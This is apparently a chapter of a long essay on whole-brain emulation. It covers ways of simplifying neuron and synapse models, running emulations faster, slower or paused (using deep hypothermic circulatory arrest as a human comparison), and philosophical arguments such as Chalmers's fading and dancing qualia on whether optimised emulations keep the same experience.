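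Rescaling can keep a neuron's total input about right while changing which neurons supply it. For the example neuron, a cut to 4,096 synapses would remove nearly 6,000 of its sources. If one of those sources was part of the link between a face and a name, strengthening the remaining synapses would not restore its contribution.

### One strength for every synapse, or none stored at all

In the original cortical model, neurons of the same type receive different numbers of inputs. Dasbach and colleagues found that in this model they could replace every synaptic strength with the average for its group, which left three values for all 299 million synapses and saved 2.39 gigabytes of memory. Over 15 minutes of simulated activity, the firing rates, irregularity and correlations that the benchmark checks stayed the same.

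The collapse worked because differences in the number of inputs outweighed differences in their strength. Strengths in this model vary by only about 10% around their average. In real cortex, a few synapses can be orders of magnitude stronger than the typical one, and Dasbach and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their conclusions apply to such networks.

The team's standard of success also limits what the result can show about an individual. To decide how much error to allow, the team built several versions of the model with different random wiring and measured how much their statistics differed. An optimised version passed if its statistics differed from the original's by no more than that. This makes sense for a model of cortex in general, and the paper calls features specific to one random version "meaningless". In an emulation, however, those features include the person's memories.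 Engineers could swap a person's cortex for a stranger's and still pass the test, as long as the two had similar statistics.

Several early speed tests were weaker still because they used only 10 seconds of simulated activity. Dasbach and colleagues moved each neuron's spikes to random times and found that, with 10 seconds of activity from the model, they could not distinguish the resulting correlations from the real ones. With 15 minutes, the difference was clear. Senk and colleagues add that theorists can calculate the average activity of each group of neurons in this model without simulating the neurons. They ask teams whose machines cannot store separate, changeable connection strengths to say so when they report results.

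CerebroSim goes further and regenerates individual synapses from a random seed whenever a neuron spikes, instead of storing them. A more compact index reduced CerebroSim's memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses brought it down to 21.8%. The idea is not new. In 2022, a system of 345 reprogrammable chips that generated its connections this way ran the one-millimetre cortical model four times faster than real time.

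This method is lossless for fixed, randomly drawn wiring, because the seed and the statistical rules fully determine it. No short seed would reproduce a person's wiring. A 64-bit seed can select at most about 18 billion billion different networks. If the strength of each of 100 trillion synapses is stored in one byte, the number of possible brains has about 240 trillion digits, so the chance that any such seed produces a given person's brain is effectively zero.

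Engineers could generate a typical brain and store only how the person's brain differs from it. The more predictable the wiring, the more memory this would save. But learned synapses are probably among the least predictable, and the list of differences would grow as the person learned more.

### Learned stand-ins for single neurons

A simpler neuron can save a great deal of arithmetic while keeping the synapses. Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, reduced a detailed model of a cortical neuron to a single compartment plus a small neural network that stands in for the dendrites. The voltage *V* of the cell body then follows

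$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I_{\text{known}} + f(V, z), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = h(V, z)$$

*C* is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and *I*_known is the current through the channels that the model still represents. The functions *f* and *h* are learned, and the variables in *z* summarise the state of the whole dendritic tree. The team trained the network on the detailed model's cell-body voltage until the simple cell reproduced it. The simplified neuron needed as little as a tenth of the computation.

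The variables in *z* do not correspond to particular branches, and the learned equations do not specify where on the tree an input arrives. An emulation built from these simplified cells would lose the way neighbouring inputs reinforce each other unless it represented that effect separately.

Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, replaced detailed models of whole cells with neural networks. They began with models of 37 human inhibitory neurons, fitted in about 2,000 slightly different versions. For each of three cell types, they trained a network to predict the voltage of the cell body from the injected current and a few characteristics of the cell. The network for the most numerous type used six characteristics, including resting voltage and average spike height. An earlier design had used only two, and going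 back to two nearly tripled the error in the intervals between spikes.

The detailed solver needed 36,200 seconds to compute 10,000 voltage traces one at a time. Running on a gaming graphics card, the neural network was 1,940 times faster, and 3,640 times faster when it processed five traces at once.

The neural network's voltages differed from the detailed models' by 1.7% to 2.7%, and its spike counts by 12% to 19%. In about one trace in 50, it predicted no spikes when the detailed model fired. The detailed models' spike counts differed from recordings of the living cells by 35% to 50%, so the neural network was a smaller source of error than the models it imitated. An emulation that used it would still have both errors.

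This would not make an emulation 3,640 times faster. The tests used steady currents, whereas a neuron in the brain receives thousands of separate inputs across its dendrites. The network also processes the entire course of a current at once, but a neuron's next input in a brain depends partly on its own earlier spikes, so the program would have to work in short stretches. *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026) points out that training time can also cancel the advantage of using a neural network. Using one network per cell type would spread the training time over millions of neurons, but it would also reduce each cell's individuality to a handful of numbers.

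### Averages for whole regions

A region-level model has no neurons. *Virtual Brain Inference*, a software toolkit for fitting such models to brain recordings, includes one that describes each region by its average firing rate *r* and average voltage *v*. According to *Virtual Brain Inference (VBI), a flexible and integrative toolkit*, they change as follows:

$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = 2rv + \frac{\Delta}{\pi\tau}, \qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2 - (\pi\tau r)^2 + J\tau r + \eta + I$$

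*J* is the strength of the synapses within the region, η is the typical excitability of its neurons, Δ is how much that excitability varies, τ is a time constant, and *I* is the input from outside, including other regions. Mathematicians can derive these equations exactly from a population of spiking neurons only under three conditions, none of which real brain regions meet: the population is infinite, every neuron connects to every other, and excitability follows one particular bell-shaped curve.

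CerebroSim divides the brain into 19,968 blocks. If two numbers described each block, the state of the whole brain would take about 40,000 numbers, and a table of connections between the blocks would take about 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card. Such a model may be good enough to study how a seizure spreads. But it would treat all the neurons in a block as identical, and two people with the same regional averages would have the same program.

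### Replacing a circuit, or the whole mind

Engineers might instead keep most of the emulation and replace one circuit with a program trained on that circuit's inputs and outputs. Nobody has tested this inside a whole-brain emulation, because none exists. The retina would be one of the better candidates, since it turns light into spikes in a fairly regular way and probably stores little about the person's life. Much of the cortex would be a poor candidate, because its responses depend on what the person has learned. A replacement can reliably imitate the original circuit only in the kinds of situation that occurred during its training, and it would also have to change with new experience as the original would.

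Some researchers already train models on recordings of the whole brain. *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain* (2025) uses the term "surrogate brains" for models meant mainly to predict the brain's future activity from its past activity. The models' internal states don't have to correspond to the brain's neurons and synapses.

The last step is to train a program only on what the person says and does, like the diary-trained language model that Zanichelli and colleagues classify as a simulation. Such a program could run on ordinary hardware many times faster than the person could talk.

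An emulation could run faster by replaying stored answers to common questions, but each replay would skip the brain activity that the question would have caused. Suppose people often ask an emulated woman her name, and engineers save her reply and play it back instead of running her brain. The reply would be correct, but she would not remember being asked. To fix this, the program would have to work out how the skipped activity would have changed her synapses, which requires most of the computation that the stored answer was meant to avoid.

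### What happens to the example neuron

The table shows what remains of the neuron, with its 1,000 compartments and 10,000 synapses, after each rewrite on its own.

| Rewrite | Electrical state | Synapses | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware, event-driven synapses, early spikes | All 4,000 numbers, apart from rounding | All 50,000 numbers | Intact |
| Nine-bit strengths | All 4,000 numbers | All synapses, with rounded strengths | Small changes may vanish |
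| Pruning to 4,096 inputs | All 4,000 numbers | 41% of the synapses | Only at the remaining synapses |
| One average strength per group | All 4,000 numbers | Positions and delays, no individual strengths | None |
| Synapses from a random seed | All 4,000 numbers | Random ones instead of the person's | None |
| One compartment with learned dendrites | Cell body, plus a few learned variables | Strengths and delays, but no positions on the branches | Possible, except for rules that depend on the branch |
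| Point neuron | Two numbers, voltage and recent input | Strengths and delays, but no positions | Possible with simple rules |
| Neural network for the whole cell | Cell-body voltage only | None in the published version | None in the published version |
| Regional average | Two numbers for the whole region | None | None for individual synapses |
| Model trained on inputs and outputs | Nothing that corresponds to the cell | None | Only what engineers add |

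Replacing a detailed neuron model with a point neuron reduces the arithmetic by a factor of thousands but leaves about 90% of the memory in use. The detailed neuron needs from a few hundred million to more than a billion operations per second of brain time, while a point neuron needs at most 40,000. The detailed neuron's electrical state takes only 32 kilobytes at eight bytes per number, while its synapses take 320 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. To shrink the memory much further, engineers would have to remove or compress the synapses.

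## Running slowly, quickly or with interruptions

Engineers could change an emulation's schedule without changing any of its equations or synapses. They could run it at a hundredth of the brain's speed or a thousand times faster, stop it overnight, or split the work between machines in different countries. The schedule clearly matters to people who want to interact with the emulation, but it is much less clear that it matters to the emulated person.

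### What has to happen on time

People in conversation usually begin a reply about 0.2 seconds after the other speaker stops. Telephone engineers try to keep the delay on a call below 0.15 seconds in each direction, because longer delays make callers talk over each other. An emulation with a real-time factor of 65, the best the Fudan model achieved, would take 13 seconds to begin its reply. Hearing and speaking would also take 65 times as long, so a five-second question and a ten-second answer would take more than 16 minutes.

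A robot body sets stricter limits. When a person's head turns, a reflex moves the eyes the other way within about 0.01 seconds, which keeps the view steady. Someone who starts to tip over corrects it with the leg muscles after about 0.1 seconds. Until then the body falls like an upside-down pendulum, and its lean θ grows roughly as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

Here θ₀ is the lean at the start, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of the body's centre of mass. If *h* is one metre, a lean of one degree barely grows in 0.1 seconds, but it passes 45 degrees after about a second and a half. An emulation running 65 times slower than real time would make its correction after 6.5 seconds, when the robot had already fallen. At half speed, it would make the correction when the lean had reached only 1.2 degrees, so a slightly slow emulation might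 keep the robot upright. Engineers could also use a separate controller for the fastest reflexes.

None of these limits applies in a virtual world slowed by the same factor. If an emulated woman knocks a cup off a virtual table, it hits the floor after 0.4 seconds of simulated time. At a factor of 65, the fall takes 26 seconds by the laboratory clock, but her nerves and arm slow by the same factor, so she is as likely to catch it as she ever was. She could also talk normally with other emulations running at her speed.

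### Why an emulation cannot feel its own speed

The program computes each state of the emulation from the one before:

$$x_{n+1} = F(x_n, u_n)$$

The complete state after step *n*, including every voltage, synapse and spike in transit, is *x*ₙ, and *u*ₙ is the input from the virtual world. The next state, *x*ₙ₊₁, depends only on *x*ₙ and *u*ₙ, so it is the same whether the computer spends a microsecond or a century on the step. Anything the woman could remember, suspect or say about her speed must be part of this state, so she has the same thoughts about it at every speed.

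A simulated person cannot tell from her own clocks how fast the simulation is running, because her heartbeat, her virtual wristwatch and her brain's sense of time all advance with the number of simulation steps. If she counts to sixty while watching the second hand, her count matches the watch whether it took a minute or an hour outside the simulation.

This argument holds only if the hardware's timing does not affect the simulated state. A machine that discarded late spikes to stay on schedule would change the network whenever it fell behind. The argument also proves only that she could not notice or report her speed. Someone who thinks some features of experience never affect memory or speech could accept the argument and still believe that a slow run feels different.

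The woman could work out her speed at once by watching a live camera feed of the laboratory, as long as she trusted the feed. If she ran 65 times slower than a brain, the second hand of a clock would go round about once for every second she experienced, and twelve hours of daylight would pass in 11 minutes. If she ran a thousand times faster than a brain, a falling cup would take more than six minutes to land, and each frame from a camera recording 60 frames per second would stay in front of her for 17 seconds. Engineers could remove these clues by recording the scene and replaying it at her own rate.

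### Whose minutes count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky call this variable the subjective rate of time and distinguish it from a person's impression of how fast time is passing. A stimulant may make an hour seem long, but the brain's basic computations probably run at about their usual speed. An emulation running a thousand times faster would do about 17 minutes of thinking in a second.

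In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that when the length of an experience matters morally, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They state this principle without arguing for it and illustrate it with a four-year prison sentence. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human's, four calendar years would feel like four thousand, while four subjective years would be over in about 35 hours. For a mind running 65 times slower, four calendar years would feel like about three weeks.

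The opposing view is that physical duration counts, because ten minutes of pain contain more pain than five. But a longer pain is obviously worse only when the pains are otherwise alike. Ten minutes at one speed and five minutes at twice that speed differ in rate as well as length, and the two sides disagree about whether the rate matters. Slow emulations are a problem for the physical view. A ten-minute headache would last almost 11 hours in an emulation running 65 times slower than real time, so engineers could apparently make it less bad by buying faster chips, although the woman with the headache would never know. Defenders of the view can accept that, but they must then explain how a harm can grow without its victim being able to tell.

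*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, imagines an economy of emulated workers, or "ems", who change speed by paying for different hardware. Ems who often talk to each other would settle on a few common speeds, and those who deal with ordinary people would stay near human speed. A fast em would want a small body, because short limbs swing faster than long ones. At a thousand times human speed, the natural body would be about a millimetre tall, and gravity would seem weaker and wind stronger.

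Fast ems would also have to live close together to meet comfortably in virtual reality, which Hanson says is possible when signals take less time than their reactions. A 0.2-second reaction shrinks to 0.2 milliseconds at a thousand times human speed. Light covers 60 kilometres in that time, so two such ems could be at most 30 kilometres apart if a signal has to go there and back.

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. He argues for the upper end in the chapter *Scales* on the grounds that neurons work in parallel and electronic signals travel far faster than nerve signals. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, over a million times faster than in the quickest nerve. Measured simulations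 are far slower than this, even for one square millimetre of cortex.

Memory limits the savings from running an emulation slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, which describes Hanson's reasoning, points out that an emulation running at half speed needs half the computing power but about the same memory. Because a real-time emulation already needs most of its chips to hold the synapses, running it at a tenth of the speed on the same kind of chip would save almost nothing. A slow emulation would be cheap only if it kept most of its synapses in slower storage.

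### Pauses, snapshots and restarts

The equation that updates the simulated brain doesn't include real-world time, so a pause doesn't change the brain's state, whether it lasts a second or a century. A simulated woman paused halfway through a word would finish the word when the simulation resumed. She would learn about the pause from a calendar or from a visitor who had aged. Sleep is different, because the brain stays active and sleepers often wake with some idea of the time.

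To switch the machine off during a pause, engineers would have to save a snapshot of the synapses, the electrical state of every neuron, the spikes in transit and the current position of any random number generator. If the snapshot is complete and the arithmetic repeatable, the restarted run is identical to an uninterrupted one. With fresh random numbers it would soon differ, as Nolte and colleagues' restarted runs did, but it would still be a normal continuation.

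If the hardware fails on Friday and engineers restore Monday's snapshot, the woman has no memory of the days between. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford a copy at least every five subjective minutes. For an emulation that learns and runs in real time, with 3.2 petabytes of synapse data, that means writing about 11 terabytes a second, which only the storage systems of the largest supercomputers could manage. Saving only the synapses that had changed would reduce that rate.

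### Patients whose brain activity stopped

The closest human equivalent to a pause is deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. Surgeons use it to repair the aorta where it arches above the heart, which can mean stopping the blood supply to the brain. *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ziganshin and Elefteriades, 2013) describes the procedure at Yale. The team cools the patient to 18 or 19 °C over 30 to 40 minutes, packs the head in ice and stops the circulation. In 394 patients, the arrest lasted 31 minutes on average and 66 at most. Rewarming usually takes about an hour.

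Cooling normally silences the electrical activity that electrodes record on the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), but the temperature at which this happens varies. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001) followed 109 patients and found that the EEG went silent at 17.8 °C on average. Only 60% of the patients had gone silent by the time they reached 18 °C or had cooled for 30 minutes. Silence was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling. Studies that use temperature alone to judge silence may therefore include people whose EEG never went silent.

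Three research groups looked for lasting effects on memory. Percy, Widman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs* (2009), sent questionnaires to patients in mentally demanding jobs. The 29 who replied had had their circulation stopped for 27.4 minutes on average. They and their informants, usually spouses, rated the change since surgery on a scale where 3 meant "not much change". Patients averaged 3.01 and informants 3.00, nearly the same as for 21 similar patients whose circulation was not stopped during surgery. But another 16 patients did not reply, and a questionnaire can miss small losses.

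Reich, Uysal and colleagues (1999), in *Neuropsychologic outcome after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults*, tested 149 patients before surgery, 76 of whom then had an arrest, and retested 77 of the 149 at the later follow-up. Arrests of 25 minutes or more predicted poorer memory and fine movement. Chau, Friedman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, also tested patients before and after surgery. They found deficits in 11 of 29 patients with arrest and 13 of 33 without, and deficits were no more common after longer arrests. This suggests that heart surgery itself causes some of the harm.

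The results conflict on whether a long arrest damages the brain, which can run short of oxygen even when cold, a risk an emulation would not face. They agree fairly well that people keep their old memories after half an hour with almost no electrical activity in the brain, which is what matters for pausing an emulation. Standard memory tests mainly measure how well someone learns new material, so the best evidence about old memories is that spouses noticed little change and patients could still do their jobs. Ziganshin and Elefteriades, who favour the method, add an anecdote about a 78-year-old woman who spelled her surgeon's twelve-letter name forwards and backwards the morning after the operation.

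Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite circulatory arrest as evidence that long-term memories do not depend on ongoing activity. In their survey of 312 neuroscientists, 70.5% agreed that these memories are stored mainly in connections and synaptic strengths, but 46.5% thought that reading a memory out of a brain might also require measuring changing activity. According to *Structural brain preservation*, short-term memory probably depends on temporary states of the cells, which a pause in a living brain would destroy. A digital snapshot could save those states too, using far less memory than the synapses take up.

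Researchers have stopped animal tissue more completely. German, Akdaş and colleagues cooled slices of mouse hippocampus into a glass-like solid, cold enough to stop molecules moving, and kept them that way for up to seven days (*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, 2026). After rewarming, the neurons fired again and their synapses could still strengthen with use, though one pathway responded more weakly to strong stimulation. The experiment shows that the cellular processes behind memory can restart, but it did not test whether any particular memory survived. Roundworms have kept a learned behaviour through freezing and revival, but *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that nobody has independently repeated that result.

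Mice in artificial hibernation kept their memories even though their hippocampal neurons became much less active and lost many synapses (*Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*). The surviving synapses included a group whose axon endings each contact several partners. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) concludes that the spatial arrangement of synapses matters more than the strength of each one. Unlike a paused program, a resting brain evidently keeps changing.

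None of this shows what happens to experience during the stop. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, tried to find out by studying 36 patients. During the arrest, a tablet displayed images and headphones played the words "apple", "pear" and "banana". Only nine EEG recordings were usable; six were flat during the arrest, and three showed delta waves, the slow rhythm of deep sleep.

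None of the 35 patients interviewed afterwards remembered the words. When the team asked them for the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients named the correct fruits, but these are among the most common fruits, and the study had no comparison group that had not heard the words. Three patients described other memories, including a conversation with God. Nobody knows when those memories formed, and none of those three patients had a usable recording.

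Even with flawless recordings, the patients' memories could not show whether experience stopped while the brain was silent or continued without being remembered.

### Steps computed far apart or out of order

Computers already spread a simulation's computations unevenly over time. Boards that simulate a square millimetre of cortex at 20 times the brain's speed would sit idle for 95% of each step if engineers slowed them to real time. CerebroSim has about 7,700 neurons per processor core, so neurons that fire together in simulated time may be processed at quite different moments.

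A slower emulation can run on machines that are farther apart. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a spike has 1.5 milliseconds to reach its target, the machines sending and receiving it can be up to 300 kilometres apart when the emulation runs in real time, ignoring other network delays. If it runs 65 times slower, they can be up to 19,500 kilometres apart, nearly halfway round the world.

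Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) extends this kind of reasoning until it fails. In the story, scientists keep a young man's brain in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by making his neurons fire in the right patterns. After a drunken watchman splits the brain in two, the scientists drop one normal condition of experience after another.

| Condition dropped | What the scientists do | Equivalent for an emulation |
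|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Plan to join the halves with wires | Run the halves in different data centres |
| Causal connection | Give each half recorded impulses in place of the other half's | Replay stored spikes to each half |
| Synchronisation | Run the halves on different days | Compute the halves months apart |
| Spatial arrangement | Ignore which way the halves face | Store neurons anywhere in memory |
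| Identity of the neurons | Replace a worn-out neuron with one like it | Move a neuron to another chip |

The character Cassander objects that each condition might be essential. The others reply that no neuron could register the change, and that the brain would report the same experience if they connected it to a mouth. Ten centuries later every neuron has its own bath and operator. An operator named Spoilar realises that a single neuron could fire on behalf of several identical ones. If timing and order do not matter either, one firing from each type of neuron is enough for every possible experience, and the neurons in anybody's head already supply those firings. But if experience is that easy to produce, having experiences is no evidence that one has a normal brain, or that the neuroscience behind the argument is true.

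Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) applies the idea to computers. Paul Durham experiments on a copy of his own mind, which counts aloud while computers in different places calculate its moments further and further apart and in scrambled order. The copy notices no difference. Durham concludes that a mind's states need no particular order or place, and that scattered dust could contain them.

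### Where to stop the argument

The scientists in Zuboff's story give up causal connection because wires are too slow. The rest of the brain would keep running at normal speed, so late impulses would disrupt the pattern of firing. A program can hold every neuron at its current step until the last spike arrives, so spreading an emulation across the world gives no reason to replace real messages with recordings.

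Running the steps in scrambled order is different, because the computer needs state 6 to calculate state 7. Guessing state 6 is not feasible, since the electrical state alone takes up trillions of bytes. In practice, somebody has to run the emulation in order first, store the states, and then recompute them in a shuffled sequence. The copy's calm counting is little evidence that the shuffled pass produces experience, because the ordered run had already fixed every word and the count would be the same either way.

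Existing simulators already calculate some things out of clock order. For example, Feng, Zeng and colleagues let processors run ahead of one another. But each result still depends on the earlier results that should have caused it.

One could therefore require causal connection. On this view, firings belong to one experience only if they cause each other in the right way, and even a perfect recording breaks that link. The objection that no neuron could detect the difference fails, because connection is a relation between neurons, and no single neuron detects it in an ordinary brain either. A difficulty is that half a brain receiving perfect recordings would behave exactly as it would in a whole brain, and would describe the whole experience through Zuboff's imaginary mouth, yet on this view it would not have that experience.

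Someone could accept the steps that use recordings and reject only the last one, where one neuron stands in for all. A printed alphabet contains every letter used in every novel, but it doesn't contain the novels, because a novel depends on the order of its letters. Similarly, picking out firings from different heads and centuries to match a woman's memory of her wedding takes a complete description of that memory, and the order comes from the description rather than from the firings. This objection blocks Spoilar's conclusion, but it leaves open how much scattering is too much.

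Another option is to require that the parts of an experience occur together in physical time. That would rule out running the halves of a brain on different days. But it would also count against ordinary emulations, whose processors work through thousands of neurons in turn, unless its defenders can say how close in time the parts must be.

The most demanding view is that experience needs continuous physical activity. Cassander hints at something similar when he worries about disrupting an "experiential field". On this view, a pause ends one stream of experience and a restart begins another, even if the snapshot is perfect. The hypothermia studies cannot refute this view, because a patient whose stream had ended and restarted would give the same answers in an interview. They don't strongly support it either, because a cold brain still runs at 12 to 25% of its normal metabolic rate, and a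 flat scalp recording does not prove that every neuron is silent.

The view also needs to specify which activity has to continue. Between two steps, the simulated brain does not change, but the computer's clock keeps running and its memory chips refresh their contents every few tens of milliseconds. If that activity counts, a brief pause is harmless and only switching the machine off breaks the stream. If only activity that advances the simulated brain counts, every emulation that works in steps has a break between each step and the next, even one that runs at the speed of a living brain.

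## Whether an optimised emulation has the same experience

Suppose engineers rewrite an emulated woman's program to run ten times faster, and she still talks, remembers and jokes exactly as before. Her reports cannot settle whether red still looks the same to her, or whether she experiences anything at all, because the engineers designed the rewrite to preserve those reports. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the pain of a headache, qualia. They disagree about what must stay the same in a machine to preserve its qualia. The main candidates are its inputs and outputs, its functional organisation and its physical causal structure.

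### Three kinds of sameness

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, compare machines that behave alike but work differently. Their example is a circuit with two stored bits, *x* and *y*, which receives an input bit *u* at each step and updates itself by

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = x \oplus u$$

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The circuit's output is *x*. If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the outputs are 0, 1, 0.

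A lookup table can give the same outputs as the circuit by listing every possible input history with its correct output. For runs of up to ten steps, it needs 2,046 rows. But nothing in the table corresponds to *y*. An engineer can change what the circuit does next by forcing *y* to 1 halfway through a run, but can't make an equivalent change to the table.

Functional organisation is more demanding. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defines it by the number of parts in a system, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the previous states of all the parts and on the inputs. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) formalises this as a combinatorial-state automaton, an abstract machine whose state is a list of separate entries. For the two-bit circuit, the list is (*x*, *y*), and eight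 rules cover every combination of *x*, *y* and *u*. A physical machine implements the automaton if it has a part for each entry and the parts would follow all the rules, including those for situations that never arise.

Physical causal structure is the pattern of which physical components act on which. If an engineer builds the circuit from two memory elements wired to each other, each element changes the other directly. On an ordinary computer, *x* and *y* are stored as electric charges in a memory chip, and a processor reads them, computes the new values and writes them back. The two machines can have the same organisation by Chalmers's definition, but their physical causal structures differ.

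Moving an emulation to a new chip or sending its spikes early preserves its functional organisation, provided the arithmetic is exact. Event-driven updating also preserves it, but only if we ignore the times between events, when the program doesn't compute voltages. Merging duplicate synapses leaves every neuron's behaviour unchanged, so it preserves the organisation at the level of neurons but not of synapses. Pruning and rounding change the rules the emulation follows. A program trained on the woman's conversations preserves, at best, her inputs and outputs. Nearly every rewrite changes the physical structure.

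The level of detail therefore matters. Chalmers requires one fine enough to determine everything the system can do, and thinks the level of neurons is probably enough for a brain. If the branches of cortical neurons do much of the computing, the description must include them too.

### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

Chalmers defends the principle that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious being, and in the corresponding state, has exactly the same kind of experience. The paper gives two arguments, and each starts by assuming the opposite. The fading qualia argument runs as follows:

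1. Suppose a silicon copy of a person's functional organisation could have no experience at all.
2. A long series of cases connects the person to the copy. In each case, surgeons have replaced one more neuron with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. The organisation never changes, so neither does behaviour.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single replacement or fades gradually.
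4. If it vanishes, one neuron makes the difference between a rich visual world and nothing. The laws of nature would need a sudden jump unlike any in known physics.
5. If it fades, somebody in the middle of the series is at a basketball game, praising the bright red and yellow uniforms, while seeing only a dull pink. This person is attentive and rational, yet wrong about almost everything they experience.
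6. Neither outcome is believable, so the silicon copy probably has experience after all.

The argument depends most on step 5. Chalmers distinguishes the person in the series, who reasons as well as anyone, from patients with brain damage who insist that they can see when they are blind, because those patients' reasoning is impaired. John Searle, a philosopher who doubted that computers could be conscious, imagined that as the chips go in, you realise with horror that you are going blind, but hear your own voice say that you see a red object. Chalmers answers that the horror has nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have done anyway, and Searle surely does not think that the chips feel it.

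The argument leaves open whether the copy's red looks like the person's red. The dancing qualia argument covers that:

1. Suppose two systems with the same organisation could have different experiences, so that one sees red where the other sees blue.
2. Convert one into the other in ten stages, replacing a tenth of the system each time. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable steps to bridge them, so at least one stage must bring a noticeable difference.
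3. Build the replacement for that tenth and install it in the first person's head as a backup, with a switch that selects either the original circuit or the backup.
4. Each flip of the switch now changes the person's experience from one colour to another.
5. The organisation is the same in both positions, so the person notices nothing, however often the switch flips and however carefully they look.
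6. Such a large gap between experience and judgement is hard to believe, so the original supposition is probably false.

Engineers could build the switch in software. Suppose version A of an emulation updates every neuron on graphics processors, and version B runs the same equations on a different kind of chip, with whole-number arithmetic so that the spikes match exactly. The engineers divide the neurons into ten groups and run both versions of one group side by side, while a single stored bit controls which version's spikes reach the other nine. They can flip the bit a thousand times while the woman describes a sunset. If the versions gave her noticeably different colours, the sunset would flicker between them, but she would never mention it because her spikes would be the same either way.

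Running this test would produce no new evidence about her experience. Both versions send the same spikes, so the engineers know in advance that she will report nothing odd, and Chalmers says the same of the surgical version. The argument depends entirely on the premise that a rational person who is paying attention notices a large change in their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects that premise, arguing that introspection could easily miss a real difference if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same. The fading argument has a related difficulty, since someone who distrusts what the all-silicon copy says about its experience has no obvious reason to trust a person who is half silicon.

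Chalmers's best answer is that giving up the premise leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. The molecules in a person's neurons change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same job. If experience depended on such details, our own experience of colour might be changing back and forth now without our noticing. The same worry would apply to an emulation whose operating system moves its data from one memory chip to another.

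The argument does not rule out that speed alone affects experience, because engineers cannot plug a circuit from a fast emulation straight into a slow one. If they slowed the fast version down first, speed would be the only remaining possible cause of a difference, and Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to alter colours when nothing else could. The argument also allows differences too small to notice, but these could not add up to much over fifty software updates. The first and fiftieth versions still have the same organisation, so the argument applies to them directly and limits the total difference to ten unnoticeable steps.

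Neither argument covers a rewrite that changes the organisation. If engineers round the synapses, the spikes differ, and the woman might notice a change. The rounding might also alter the circuits she would use to notice it. Kanai and Ma deal with approximate copies by assuming that a small change in organisation can cause only a proportionately small change in experience. If *d* measures each kind of difference, and *A* and *B* are the two versions, then

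$$d_{\text{experience}}(A,B) \le L \cdot d_{\text{organisation}}(A,B)$$

Nobody knows the value of *L*, or how to measure the left-hand side. The noise floor gives a rough guide, since ordinary variation in firing does not seem to change how red looks. A rewrite is therefore unlikely to change the experience much if its errors are smaller than this variation and do not all go in the same direction.

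### A mind made of a lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an hour's sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a stored list, and judged it no more intelligent than a toaster. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, gives a version with a body, in which surgeons replace a person's brain with a computer running a workbook of spreadsheets. At every moment the computer finds the row that matches the signals from the senses, triggers the movement listed beside it, and opens the next sheet. In any circumstances, the body would behave exactly as it would with its original brain.

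No one could build a lookup table of all possible sensory histories. Even if the senses delivered only 100 bits a second, far less than real eyes do, a table covering three seconds would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. The table is still useful as a test of principle, because it would have the right inputs and outputs but almost none of the brain's organisation.

Pelczar argues that the spreadsheet person would be as conscious as anybody, and adapts the dancing argument to support this. Suppose the workbook replaces only the visual cortex, and a switch alternates between it and a natural one. The rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person still believes that nothing has changed. If sane, sober people cannot be wrong about sudden dramatic changes in what they see, the person's visual experience has not changed. The same reasoning would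 apply to hearing, touch and the other senses, until the workbook has replaced the whole brain.

Pelczar's argument is fairly persuasive when spreadsheets replace only the visual cortex, because the part of the brain that forms beliefs remains intact. It is weaker when they replace the whole brain, because Pelczar can then say that the person still believes anything only by identifying beliefs with the brain's inputs, outputs and dispositions. Pelczar defends that view of belief separately, but someone who thinks the brain's inner workings matter would reject it.

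Small tables, such as the ones simulators use for the speeds of ion channels, are less controversial. Each channel still depends on the voltage and affects it in the same way, so the organisation is preserved on Chalmers's definition. A neural network that imitates a whole neuron also preserves it if neurons are the smallest parts that matter and the imitation is accurate for every input, but not if the neuron's branches matter, since the network has none.

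### Deleting the parts that do nothing

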